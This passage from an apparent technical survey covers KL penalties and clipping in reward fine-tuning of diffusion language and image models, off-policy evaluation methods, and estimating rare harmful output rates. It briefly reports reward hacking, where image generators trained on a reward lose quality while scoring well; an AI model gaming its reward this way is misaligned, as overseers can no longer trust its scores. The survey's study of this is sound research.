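The results on LLaDA-8B are mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number.

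| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, adapted to text | 81.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 70.7 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 82.9 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

DiPOD lowered SPG's score on school mathematics by about three points. Its large gain over SPG on Sudoku also depends on a weak SPG baseline. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.2% for SPG on the same kind of puzzle at the same reply length.

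### Training without a likelihood ratio

Tang and colleagues distinguish two biases in ELBO-based training. The first is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The second is the difference between the random-order policy that the ELBO describes and the sampler that writes the replies. A tighter bound does not reduce this difference, which Turok and colleagues found to be large for fast samplers.

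Their alternative, called GDSD, avoids likelihood ratios altogether. It starts from the known form of the best policy under a KL penalty, as the energy-based methods do, but applies it to the network's predictions for a partly masked reply. If $y$ is the reply, $y_m$ a randomly masked copy of it, and $p$ the network's probability for the hidden tokens, the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid y_m)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid y_m)} - \psi A\right)^2 + \beta\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid y_m)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_m)}\right)^2$$

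where $\psi$ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose $\psi A = 0.5$. The first term is smallest when the new network gives the hidden tokens $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the probability that the old one did. Going further raises the loss again, so each reply has a built-in target, whereas clipping only removes the incentive to continue.

The exact formula also contains a normalising constant for each masked copy. One version of GDSD drops this constant. Another cancels it by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position.

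On Dream-7B, the version with this subtraction scored 91.4% on Sudoku and 83.5% on Countdown, compared with 71.8% and 66.8% for ESPO. The gains on LLaDA-8B were much smaller. The better of the two versions beat the best earlier method by 5.0 points on Sudoku, 2.1 points on Countdown and about one point on each set of math problems. Subtracting the average helped on Sudoku but lowered the Countdown score from 83.1% to 80.4%.

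These results show that diffusion language models can learn from rewards without a surrogate likelihood ratio, but not that GDSD preserves the reference model's behaviour. The $\beta$ term compares two networks' predictions on randomly masked text, which the sampler may rarely encounter. The term has no fixed relation to the KL divergence between the networks' distributions over the replies users see. The ideal predictions also depend on how the masked tokens fit together, while the network predicts each token separately, so even perfect training could only approximate the target.

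### Path penalties for image generators

Image generators that add noise at every step offer a KL penalty with a clearer meaning. Let $x_0$ be the initial noise, $x_N$ the finished picture and $x_{0:N}$ the whole path. If both policies start from the same noise distribution, the likelihood ratio of a path is a product over steps, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(x_i \mid x_{i-1})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{i-1})\right)\right]$$

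with the average taken over the new policy's paths. One can also split a path's probability into the probability of the picture and the probability of the path given the picture. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{picture}} + \mathbb{E}_{x_N}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(x_{0:N-1} \mid x_N)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:N-1} \mid x_N)\right)\right]$$

The last term is never negative, so the sum of the per-step divergences is at least as large as the divergence between the finished pictures. Keeping the sum below 10 nats therefore guarantees that the divergence between the pictures is also below 10 nats. An ELBO-based estimate for text gives no such guarantee, because it can be too high or too low.

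The last term also measures harmless changes. Suppose a generator begins with either the foreground or the background, each half of the time, and both routes lead to the same distribution of pictures. If training makes it begin with the foreground 90% of the time, that distribution doesn't change, but the path divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. A penalty on the path would push the model back toward an even split for no benefit.

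*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this penalty to flow-matching models. These models normally add no noise after a random starting point, so the method first converts them to a sampler that adds noise at each step but, in theory, keeps the same distribution at every stage. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution, which makes the KL divergence easy to compute. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without the penalty. Neither DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, nor ImageReward, a model of human preference, was the training reward.

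| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.63 (composition), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Composition (GenEval) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Composition (GenEval) | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Writing text in pictures | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Writing text in pictures | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
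| Human preference (PickScore) | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

This is the strongest evidence that a KL penalty can work without output likelihoods. On the first two tasks, it prevented most or all of the loss in quality and lowered the task score by at most 0.01. On the third, the quality scores hardly differ, but without the penalty, different random starts led to nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues also report that, with longer training, the penalised model reached the same reward as the unpenalised one with better pictures, so the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Gao and colleagues had found that the two were equivalent for language models.

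The KL penalty is stronger late in generation than early. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the divergence for a given change in velocity is proportional to $(1-t)/t$, where $t$ is the share of noise in the picture. The penalty for the same change is therefore 81 times as large when the picture is 10% noise as when it is 90% noise. This limits changes to fine detail, which emerges late, much more than changes to the overall layout.

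The upper bound also applies only to the sampler in the formula. Flow-GRPO trains with 10 noisy steps but generates pictures with the usual 40 steps. A limit on the 10-step policy is good evidence about the 40-step policy, but it does not guarantee that the same limit holds.

### Why clipping stopped restraining good images

Clipping has done worse than the KL penalty in these models. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often clipping took effect in Flow-GRPO. Ratios never rose above $1 + \epsilon$, where clipping should restrain updates towards well-rewarded pictures, but they often fell below $1 - \epsilon$, though only at the last step. Because the ratios averaged below 1, training kept raising the probability of good pictures without limit, while many bad ones dropped out of the update.

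The paper's explanation starts from the formula for one step. If $\delta$ is the shift in the mean, measured in units of the step's noise, and $\varepsilon$ is the random noise that the old policy drew, then

$$\log r = -\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2} - \delta \cdot \varepsilon$$

The average of $\log r$ is $-\|\delta\|^2/2$, which is negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ratio itself tends to be below 1 and present this as a difference between diffusion models and language models.

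That conclusion doesn't follow, because a negative average log-ratio is normal for every kind of model, including language models. Exact importance ratios always average 1 under the old policy, because multiplying the old policy's probabilities by the ratios gives the new policy's probabilities, which add up to 1. In the cleaning-product example, the ratios of 0.2 for "Never" and 1.8 for "Sure" average 1 under the old policy, while their logarithms average −0.51.

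The measured ratios therefore cannot be exact. Wang and colleagues report that they typically lie within 0.001 of 1. For exact ratios that close to 1, the average logarithm could be at most about $0.001^2/2 = 0.0000005$ below zero. This is 1/200 of the clip range of 0.0001, far too small to explain the one-sided clipping.

Averaging the log-probability over a picture's coordinates, instead of summing it, would produce the observed pattern. If $\delta$ has length 8, the exact log-ratio has an average of −32 and a standard deviation of 8. Dividing by the 65,536 coordinates of a 512-by-512 picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gives an average of −0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0001. Almost every ratio is then below 0.9999, and practically none is above 1.0001. The published formula doesn't include this division, so this explanation rests on the size of the reported numbers, and someone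 would have to confirm it in the training code.

If it is right, a clip range that looks extremely strict is loose. Changing the average over 65,536 coordinates by 0.0001 changes the total by 6.6 nats, so clipping would allow a single step's likelihood to change by a factor of about 700. ESPO's division by reply length has the same side effect in principle. Its ratio would average below 1 under the old policy even with exact likelihoods, and the shift becomes noticeable once the total log-ratio reaches a few nats.

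GRPO-Guard's correction works whatever the cause. It adds the average back to the log-ratio and rescales the result by the step's noise, which leaves only $-\delta \cdot \varepsilon$ times a factor that makes the steps comparable. Clipping then affects high and low values about equally often. The corrected quantity is no longer an importance ratio, so it can be used to limit updates but not to measure how much more likely a picture has become. GRPO-Guard also evens out the size of the updates, which differed by a factor of about 20 between steps.

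Without any KL penalty, GRPO-Guard reached about the same task scores as Flow-GRPO and lost less quality. After training on text in pictures, an average of three quality measures was 0.99 times its original value, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. After training on composition, it was 0.89, compared with 0.84 for Flow-GRPO, so considerable reward hacking remained. GRPO-Guard used a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate on this model, so slower training may account for some of the improvement.

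### Penalising fewer pictures, or comparing the pictures themselves

A path penalty slows learning on every picture, including those whose reward is accurate. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures in each batch that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. That gap suggests the training reward may be wrong about them. GARDO also gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the others for the same prompt. The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on composition. HPSv3 is a preference model that GARDO does not use in training.

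| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Penalising every picture preserved quality best but made learning much slower. The selective penalty recovered more than half of the quality that training without a penalty lost, without lowering the task score. However, it doesn't penalise a picture if the original reward model and the two extra ones all overrate the same flaw.

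GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. As with any moving reference, nothing limits the divergence from the original model, and it can grow faster than the number of resets. For normal distributions with equal variance, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the policy moves 1 nat from its current reference before each of ten resets, always in the same direction, it ends up 100 nats from the original.

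*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other weakness, that the penalty also falls on harmless changes of path. The method keeps a penalty on changes in velocity for stability and adds a reward that depends only on finished pictures. In the simplest version, this reward is a picture's average distance from the current model's other pictures for the prompt, minus its average distance from the original model's pictures.

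Suppose each picture is described by a single number, and the original model produces 0 and 4 equally often, while the current one nearly always produces 2. Another 2 is at distance 0 from the current pictures and an average distance of 2 from the original ones, so its extra reward is 0 − 2 = −2. A 4 is at an average distance of 2 from both sets, so its extra reward is 2 − 2 = 0. Training therefore favours the 4, which the model had almost stopped producing. The method needs only samples, and eight pictures per prompt from the original model were enough.

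At a GenEval score of 0.96, the best setting of the velocity penalty alone gave a Fréchet distance of 120 from the original model's pictures and a diversity of 0.174. (The Fréchet distance compares averages and covariances of image features.) The three versions of the new reward gave distances of 111 to 114 and diversities of 0.193 to 0.225, and made each training step 3–9% longer. Much of the diversity was still lost, since the original model's was 0.302. Strengthening the velocity penalty did not help, because the strongest setting never reached a GenEval score of 0.95.

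Distances between samples detect a general loss of variety well but rare new behaviour poorly. If 1% of a model's pictures change to something new and the rest stay the same, the squared discrepancy behind this reward is only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them had changed. By contrast, the KL divergence would be infinite if the original model could never produce the new pictures.

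### Was the true divergence within its budget?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns rewards, accuracy, image quality and diversity, which are often what developers care about. But a model can score well on all of them and still have moved far from its reference in ways the tests don't cover.

| Method | Main evidence | Relation to the KL divergence between final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ESPO | Reward and accuracy | ELBO-based estimate, which can be too high or too low |
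| DiPOD | Reward and accuracy; exact gap in a two-token model | Narrows the ELBO's gap but sets no limit on drift |
| GDSD | Reward and accuracy | Compares predictions on masked text; no fixed relation |
| Flow-GRPO | Task score, quality, diversity | Upper bound for the sampler used in training |
| GRPO-Guard | Task score, quality, human comparisons | None; no KL penalty |
| GARDO | Task score, quality, diversity | Covers few pictures, and the reference moves |
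| Distribution-based reward | Task score, Fréchet distance, diversity | Measures a different kind of distance |

Of these methods, only DiPOD includes a comparison with an exact likelihood, in the two-token model. The comparison confirms that the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood can grow during training, but doesn't test whether a KL penalty kept a policy within a budget.

Such a test looks feasible for some text models. Turok and colleagues showed that replaying the sampler's order gives exact likelihoods if the sampler fills in positions by a fixed rule and never edits them. Scoring 500 of the trained model's replies under both the trained and the reference model takes about as many passes as generating 1,000 replies, which is too slow for every training update but easy to do once per training run. If the log-ratios had a standard deviation of 10 nats, the estimated divergence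 would have a standard error of about 0.45 nats. The test would still miss behaviour too rare to appear in 500 replies.

For image generators, an auditor can bound the divergence from above and below. The path divergence, summed over all steps and coordinates, gives an upper bound. The auditor can get a lower bound by counting how often a recognisable feature appears in each model's pictures, because a change in that frequency requires a minimum divergence. For example, if the original model draws in a certain style 5% of the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the divergence between their pictures is at least $0.9 \log 18 + 0.1 \log (0.1/0.95) \approx 2.4$ nats.

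## Can a new policy be evaluated from old data without action probabilities?

Engineers can evaluate a new policy from old data without action probabilities if the policy can produce sample actions for the recorded situations, but the estimate then depends on a learned model whose errors are hard to bound. If they know the action probabilities, they can instead reweight the records, and can also compute a level of performance that the new policy very probably exceeds.

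*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform. People use it when a live trial could be harmful or expensive. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives automatic anaesthesia and patient diagnosis as examples. A language model agent can also cause irreversible side effects during a test (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*).

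### Reweighting the records of a single decision

Suppose a delivery robot at a busy crossing earns a reward of 0.9 for waiting and 0.7 for going. The old policy waits 80% of the time and the new one waits 40%. The new policy's average reward is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.78$, but the engineers don't know this because they only have the old policy's records.

*Ordinary importance sampling* multiplies each recorded reward by the importance ratio $\rho(a) = \pi_{\text{new}}(a)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and averages the results. This is right on average because the old policy's probabilities cancel:

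$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\rho(a)\,r(a)\right] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,r(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[r(a)\right]$$

The ratio is 0.5 for waiting and 3 for going. If ten records happen to contain seven waits and three goes, the estimate is $(7 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 3 \times 0.7)/10 = 0.945$. This is too high because the robot went three times instead of the expected two, and each of these records counts triple.

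*Self-normalised importance sampling* divides by the sum of the ratios, here 12.5, instead of the number of records, which gives 0.756. This estimate has a small bias that disappears as the data grow, but it usually varies less than the unnormalised one.

The *direct method* uses no ratios. It trains a model to predict rewards and averages the predictions over the new policy's actions. The *doubly robust* estimator then corrects these predictions with the weighted errors they make on the records:

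$$\hat V = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\hat r(a) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(a_i)\left(r_i - \hat r(a_i)\right)$$

If the model predicts 0.8 for both actions, the direct method gives 0.8 and the correction lowers it to 0.745.

| Method | Estimate from the ten records | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the rewards | 0.840 | 0.060 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.945 | 0.165 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.756 | −0.024 |
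| Direct method, predicting 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.020 |
| Doubly robust, same predictions | 0.745 | −0.035 |

The direct method does well here only because 0.8 happens to be a good guess, and more data would not correct it if the model kept predicting 0.8. With more data, the doubly robust estimate approaches the true value if either the ratios or the predictions are right. An engineer with surrogate ratios can still use it, but its accuracy then depends on the predictions.

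Reweighting also requires *coverage*, meaning the old policy must sometimes do whatever the new policy would do. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that a finite dataset can miss relevant actions even when this condition holds. For example, an action that the old policy takes once in a thousand times has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 records. The problem is often harder for industrial controllers. According to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a record's weight is zero whenever the new controller would have chosen a different setting, and old records may describe equipment that has since worn down.

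### Why long sequences are hard

When a robot takes many actions in a row, the probability of the whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the trajectory's weight is the product $\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T$ of its action ratios. Computing this weight doesn't require a model of the environment.

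But the product varies enormously. If each squared ratio averages 1.1, the squared weight of a hundred-step trajectory averages $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$. A modest policy change can cause this, such as moving from an even choice between two actions to a 66% to 34% split. A trajectory with fifty of each action then has a weight of about 0.005, and a few rare trajectories with huge weights make up most of the average. Even estimating the average weight, which is known to be 1, with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 1.4 million trajectories. In the delivery example, the squared ratio averages 2, so the average squared weight reaches about a million after twenty crossings.

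For continuous actions, the variance of the importance weights can be infinite after a single step. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that the weights have heavy tails even when both policies are bell curves. The weights have finite variance only if the new policy's variance is less than twice the old policy's.

*Per-decision importance sampling* removes some of the noise. A later action cannot change an earlier reward, so the reward at step $t$ only needs the ratios up to that step:

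$$\hat V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_t\, r_t$$

The first reward now has a weight with an average square of 1.1 instead of 13,800, but the last reward is no better off. The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise further by applying its correction at every step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be a model's prediction of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions. Huang and Jiang (2020) give the recursive form in *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, which without discounting is

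$$D_t = V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + D_{t+1} - Q(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The calculation works backwards from the last step to $D_1$, which is the estimate. If $Q$ is accurate and the environment is predictable, the term in brackets is close to zero, so a large ratio multiplies only a small number. The estimate is unbiased if the ratios are exact, but *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also requires fitting $Q$ on separate data.

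Exact probabilities therefore do not guarantee a useful answer. Liu and colleagues gave the older estimators the exact token log-probabilities of the language model that had produced the records. The new agents differed so much from that model that the log-ratios of whole trajectories reached 18 to 35 nats, depending on the task. Ordinary importance sampling ranked the agents roughly in reverse in five of six comparisons. Its average rank correlation with their true performance was −0.61, compared with −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator.

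A surrogate likelihood adds error to this variance. If it overstates the log-ratio by 0.05 at every step, each weight is too large by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$ after a hundred steps. The error can be much larger, as in the earlier bell-curve example, where the flow-matching loss with equal weights overstated one action's log-ratio by 0.21. Random noise in the surrogate also raises the average ratio, as it does with ELBO estimates.

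Self-normalising removes the factor of 148 if every trajectory has the same length and the same error. But if some trajectories end after 50 steps, their factor is only 12, so the 100-step trajectories get 12 times too much weight relative to them. The error may also depend on the action. If the surrogate overstates the log-ratio by 0.05 for one action and understates it by 0.05 for the other, a trajectory with 60 of the first and 40 of the second gets 7.4 times too much weight relative to one with the numbers reversed. In principle, an average weight far from 1 would reveal some of these errors, but over 100 steps the average is usually too noisy to show them.

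### High-confidence evaluation

A company deciding whether to deploy a policy needs to know how wrong the estimate could be. Thomas and colleagues compute a lower bound on the policy's performance that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. They first rescale each trajectory's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply it by the trajectory's weight. These weighted returns are never negative, and their expected value is the new policy's true performance.

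Standard bounds on an average fail here because they depend on the largest possible value. In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill within 20 steps, the largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, but the largest in 100,000 trajectories was 316. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap each weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on performance. They choose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data used for the bound.

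| Method | 95% lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

The average weighted return was 0.191, so only the last bound comes close to it.

They also tested the method on a simulator of a large company's website, trained on real visitor data. The old advertising policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 advertisements, and the new one earned 0.086. With two million trajectories, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With five million, it was 0.0803. This much data was realistic for the real site, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but few robots or hospitals could collect it.

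The proof requires that the weighted returns do not exceed the true performance on average. If returns can't be negative, this condition still holds when the old data lack some of the new policy's behaviour, because the omission can only lower the average. A surrogate that overstates the ratios violates the condition. In the car task, an error of 0.05 per step multiplies every weighted return by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ over 20 steps. The bound grows by the same factor if the threshold does, so the engineer would compute a "95% lower bound" of 0.42 for a policy whose true performance is about 0.19. Collecting more data would not correct this error, though it would make the result look more certain.

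The guarantee still holds if the approximate ratios are right or too low on average. For example, suppose the old policy has exact probabilities and the new one is a masked diffusion model that fills in positions in random order. The probability along one randomly drawn order is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's likelihood, so dividing it by the old policy's exact likelihood gives weights with the right average. But these weights vary even more than exact ones, so the bound may be too low to be useful.

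*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows how approximate ratios weaken a related guarantee, which concerns the outcome of a single run rather than average performance. With exact ratios, the method gives a range that contains the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. Errors in the ratios lower the guaranteed probability to $1 - \alpha - \Delta_w$, where $\Delta_w$ measures the size of those errors. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\Delta_w = 0.2$, the guarantee falls from 95% to 75%. But someone who cannot compute the true ratios usually doesn't know $\Delta_w$ either.

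### Missing probabilities for the old policy

An importance ratio has two parts, the new policy's action probability and the old policy's, and it matters a great deal which one is missing. If the old policy's probabilities are unknown, engineers can estimate them from the records of what it did. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that this often gives better results than using the true probabilities.

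In the delivery robot example, seven of the ten records are waits, so the estimated probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios become $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$ and $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and the estimate is $(7 \times 0.57 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 2 \times 0.7)/10 = 0.78$, which is exactly right because the estimated probabilities correct for the robot happening to go more often than usual.

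This only works if the engineers estimate the probabilities from the same records they reweight. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, probabilities estimated from a separate dataset gave larger errors than the true ones when data were scarce. With estimates from the same data, errors fell for all the importance-sampling methods they tested in a small grid world. The improvement was clear on one of two simulated robots and statistically insignificant on the other. The estimator is biased, but it approaches the true value as the data grow if the family of policies being fitted contains the one that generated the data.

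Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain the effect in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. For a single decision, estimating the old policy by counting turns ordinary importance sampling into a doubly robust estimator that uses each action's average recorded reward as its prediction. They prove that this lowers the variance in large samples and raises the bias in small ones.

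The same approach can help when the old policy is a diffusion model whose action probabilities cannot be computed, but the fitted policy has to be flexible enough to represent the old policy's behavior. For example, if a robot passes obstacles on either side, a Gaussian fitted to its records could assign far too little probability density to the actions it took, which would make the ratios for those actions too large.

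### Missing probabilities for the new policy

Hanna and colleagues' method still needs the new policy's probability for every recorded action, and the records contain none of the new policy's actions. But engineers can run the new policy on the recorded situations and note which actions it would choose, without carrying them out. Several methods need only these sampled actions from the new policy, not their probabilities.

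Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2019), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*, train a classifier to tell the new policy's proposed actions from the old policy's recorded ones. If the classifier gives probability $c$ that an action came from the new policy, the ratio of new to old probability is $c/(1-c)$. At the crossing, the new policy goes 60% of the time and the old one 20%, so a perfect classifier would give "go" $c = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ and a ratio of 3. Small errors matter little here, but they matter much more when $c$ is close to 1. If $c$ should be 0.9999 and the classifier gives 0.999, the ratio is 999 instead of 9,999. The method is for single decisions. Using it on a sequence of a hundred decisions would mean multiplying a hundred ratios, which would multiply their errors too.

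*Fitted Q-evaluation* does not use ratios of action probabilities. A network $Q(s,a)$ learns to predict total future reward from recorded steps. For each step, the engineer samples an action $a'$ from the new policy in the next recorded state $s'$ and trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the recorded reward is 0.9, the network currently predicts 0.7 for the next state and action, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1.593. After many rounds of training, the engineer averages the predictions over starting states to estimate the new policy's total reward. A diffusion policy can supply $a'$ as easily as any other policy. But when it proposes actions unlike those in the records, the network's predictions for them are extrapolations, which are then used as targets in the next round of training.

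*Density-ratio methods* replace the product of many action ratios with one ratio per step, which compares how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. *DualDICE* (2019) learns this ratio from the records, a sample of starting states and the new policy's actions. For a single decision in one state, its training objective reduces to minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\nu(a)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\nu(a)\right]$$

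Both averages can be estimated from samples alone. The part for "go" is $0.1\nu^2 - 0.6\nu$, which is smallest at $\nu = 3$, the correct ratio. The full method adds a term that links each state to the next. This method works only with discounted rewards, but *GenDICE* (2020) removes that limit.

*Learned simulators* predict how the environment responds, so the new policy can act in the simulation. Most predict one step at a time, and their errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. Liu and colleagues built a simulator for language-model agents that uses diffusion to generate each new observation in compressed form. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the agents' true performance, compared with 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation. But five of the six comparisons covered only five policies each, all made from the same agent by mixing in increasing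 amounts of random actions. In one of these comparisons, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The simulation is also steered by the gradient of the agent's log-likelihood, and without this guidance the correlation on a shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30. An agent based on a diffusion language model would need a surrogate for that gradient.

### STITCH-OPE and diffusion policies

In *STITCH-OPE*, Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025) tested a simulator on policies that are diffusion models. The simulator is a separate diffusion model trained on short stretches of the old policy's trajectories. To evaluate a new policy, they generated one stretch, started the next from its final state, and continued until the trajectory was complete. A second network predicted the rewards.

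Left alone, this simulator would reproduce the old policy's behaviour. At every denoising step, STITCH-OPE therefore shifts the stretch in the direction

$$\alpha\,\nabla \sum_t \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \lambda\,\nabla \sum_t \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first term favours actions the new policy would take, and the second keeps the simulator from reverting to the old policy's usual actions. A diffusion policy's network already estimates the gradient in the first term (the score), so there is no need to compute the likelihood.

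Goli and colleagues compared five methods on three simulated walking robots controlled by diffusion policies. They left out importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator because both need explicit action probabilities. In the table, regret is the performance lost by deploying the policy a method ranks first instead of the best one.

| Measure | Robot | Fitted Q | Density ratio | One-step simulator | Whole-trajectory diffusion | STITCH-OPE |
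|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log error (lower is better) | Hopper | −0.21 | −0.38 | −1.56 | −0.89 | −1.65 |
| | Walker2d | −0.59 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| | HalfCheetah | −0.19 | −1.19 | −0.24 | −0.96 | −0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Hopper | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| | Walker2d | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| | HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Regret | Hopper | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
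| | Walker2d | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| | HalfCheetah | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

STITCH-OPE was best in six of the nine comparisons, including a tie on Hopper regret at the displayed precision. Its lead in rank correlation on HalfCheetah is smaller than the standard errors. A correlation of 0.81 is high enough to help choose which policies to try first, but the 0.46 on Walker2d would be a weak basis for deploying an untested robot.

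The method is not unbiased, and two assumptions take the place of unbiasedness. The first is that no action is more than $\kappa$ times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. The second is that the simulator's probability for any event within a stretch differs from the true one by at most $\delta$. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, Goli and colleagues' theorem limits the bias to

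$$2\,R_{\max}\,\kappa^{w}\,\delta$$

where $w$ is the number of steps per stretch. The exponent is $w$ rather than the length of the whole trajectory, which is a huge improvement when $w$ is 8, the best value in their tests, and the trajectory has 768 steps. But with $\kappa = 3$, as at the crossing, $\kappa^8$ is 6,561. Keeping the bias below a tenth of $R_{\max}$ would then require a $\delta$ below 0.000008, which no learned simulator is likely to achieve. An engineer also can't verify $\kappa$ for a diffusion policy without the ratios that are missing in the first place. In practice, the method worked best with $\lambda$ smaller than $\alpha$, so it deliberately simulates a compromise between the two policies.

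Some confidence bounds also avoid importance ratios, but they rely on assumptions about a model instead. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) fits simulators to many resampled versions of the data and uses the spread of their estimates to get only an approximate bound. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) searches a chosen family of smooth functions for the lowest and highest values given by any $Q$ that fits the data well enough. The bound can be wrong if the true $Q$ lies outside this family.

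Engineers can check a sample-based method by applying it to a policy they have already deployed, leaving that policy's own records out of the data, and comparing the estimate with the policy's known performance. This tests the simulator or the $Q$ network on real behaviour, though errors may be larger for a new policy that differs more from the old ones. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates by offline estimates, then running a small number of live trials on those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.

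## Can the chance of a rare harmful output be measured?

Anyone who can sample a model's replies can estimate how often they are harmful, but measuring rare harm this way takes a huge number of samples. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent replies and finds none of them harmful. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

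If a tester samples $n$ replies and none is harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful replies is below $3/n$. A thousand harmless replies rule out rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million harmless replies, and a service with that rate would still produce about 1,000 harmful replies to a billion requests. When the rate is far below $1/n$, the sample almost always contains no harmful replies. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that sampling then cannot distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. A tester who can compute the model's output probabilities can often tell such rates apart.

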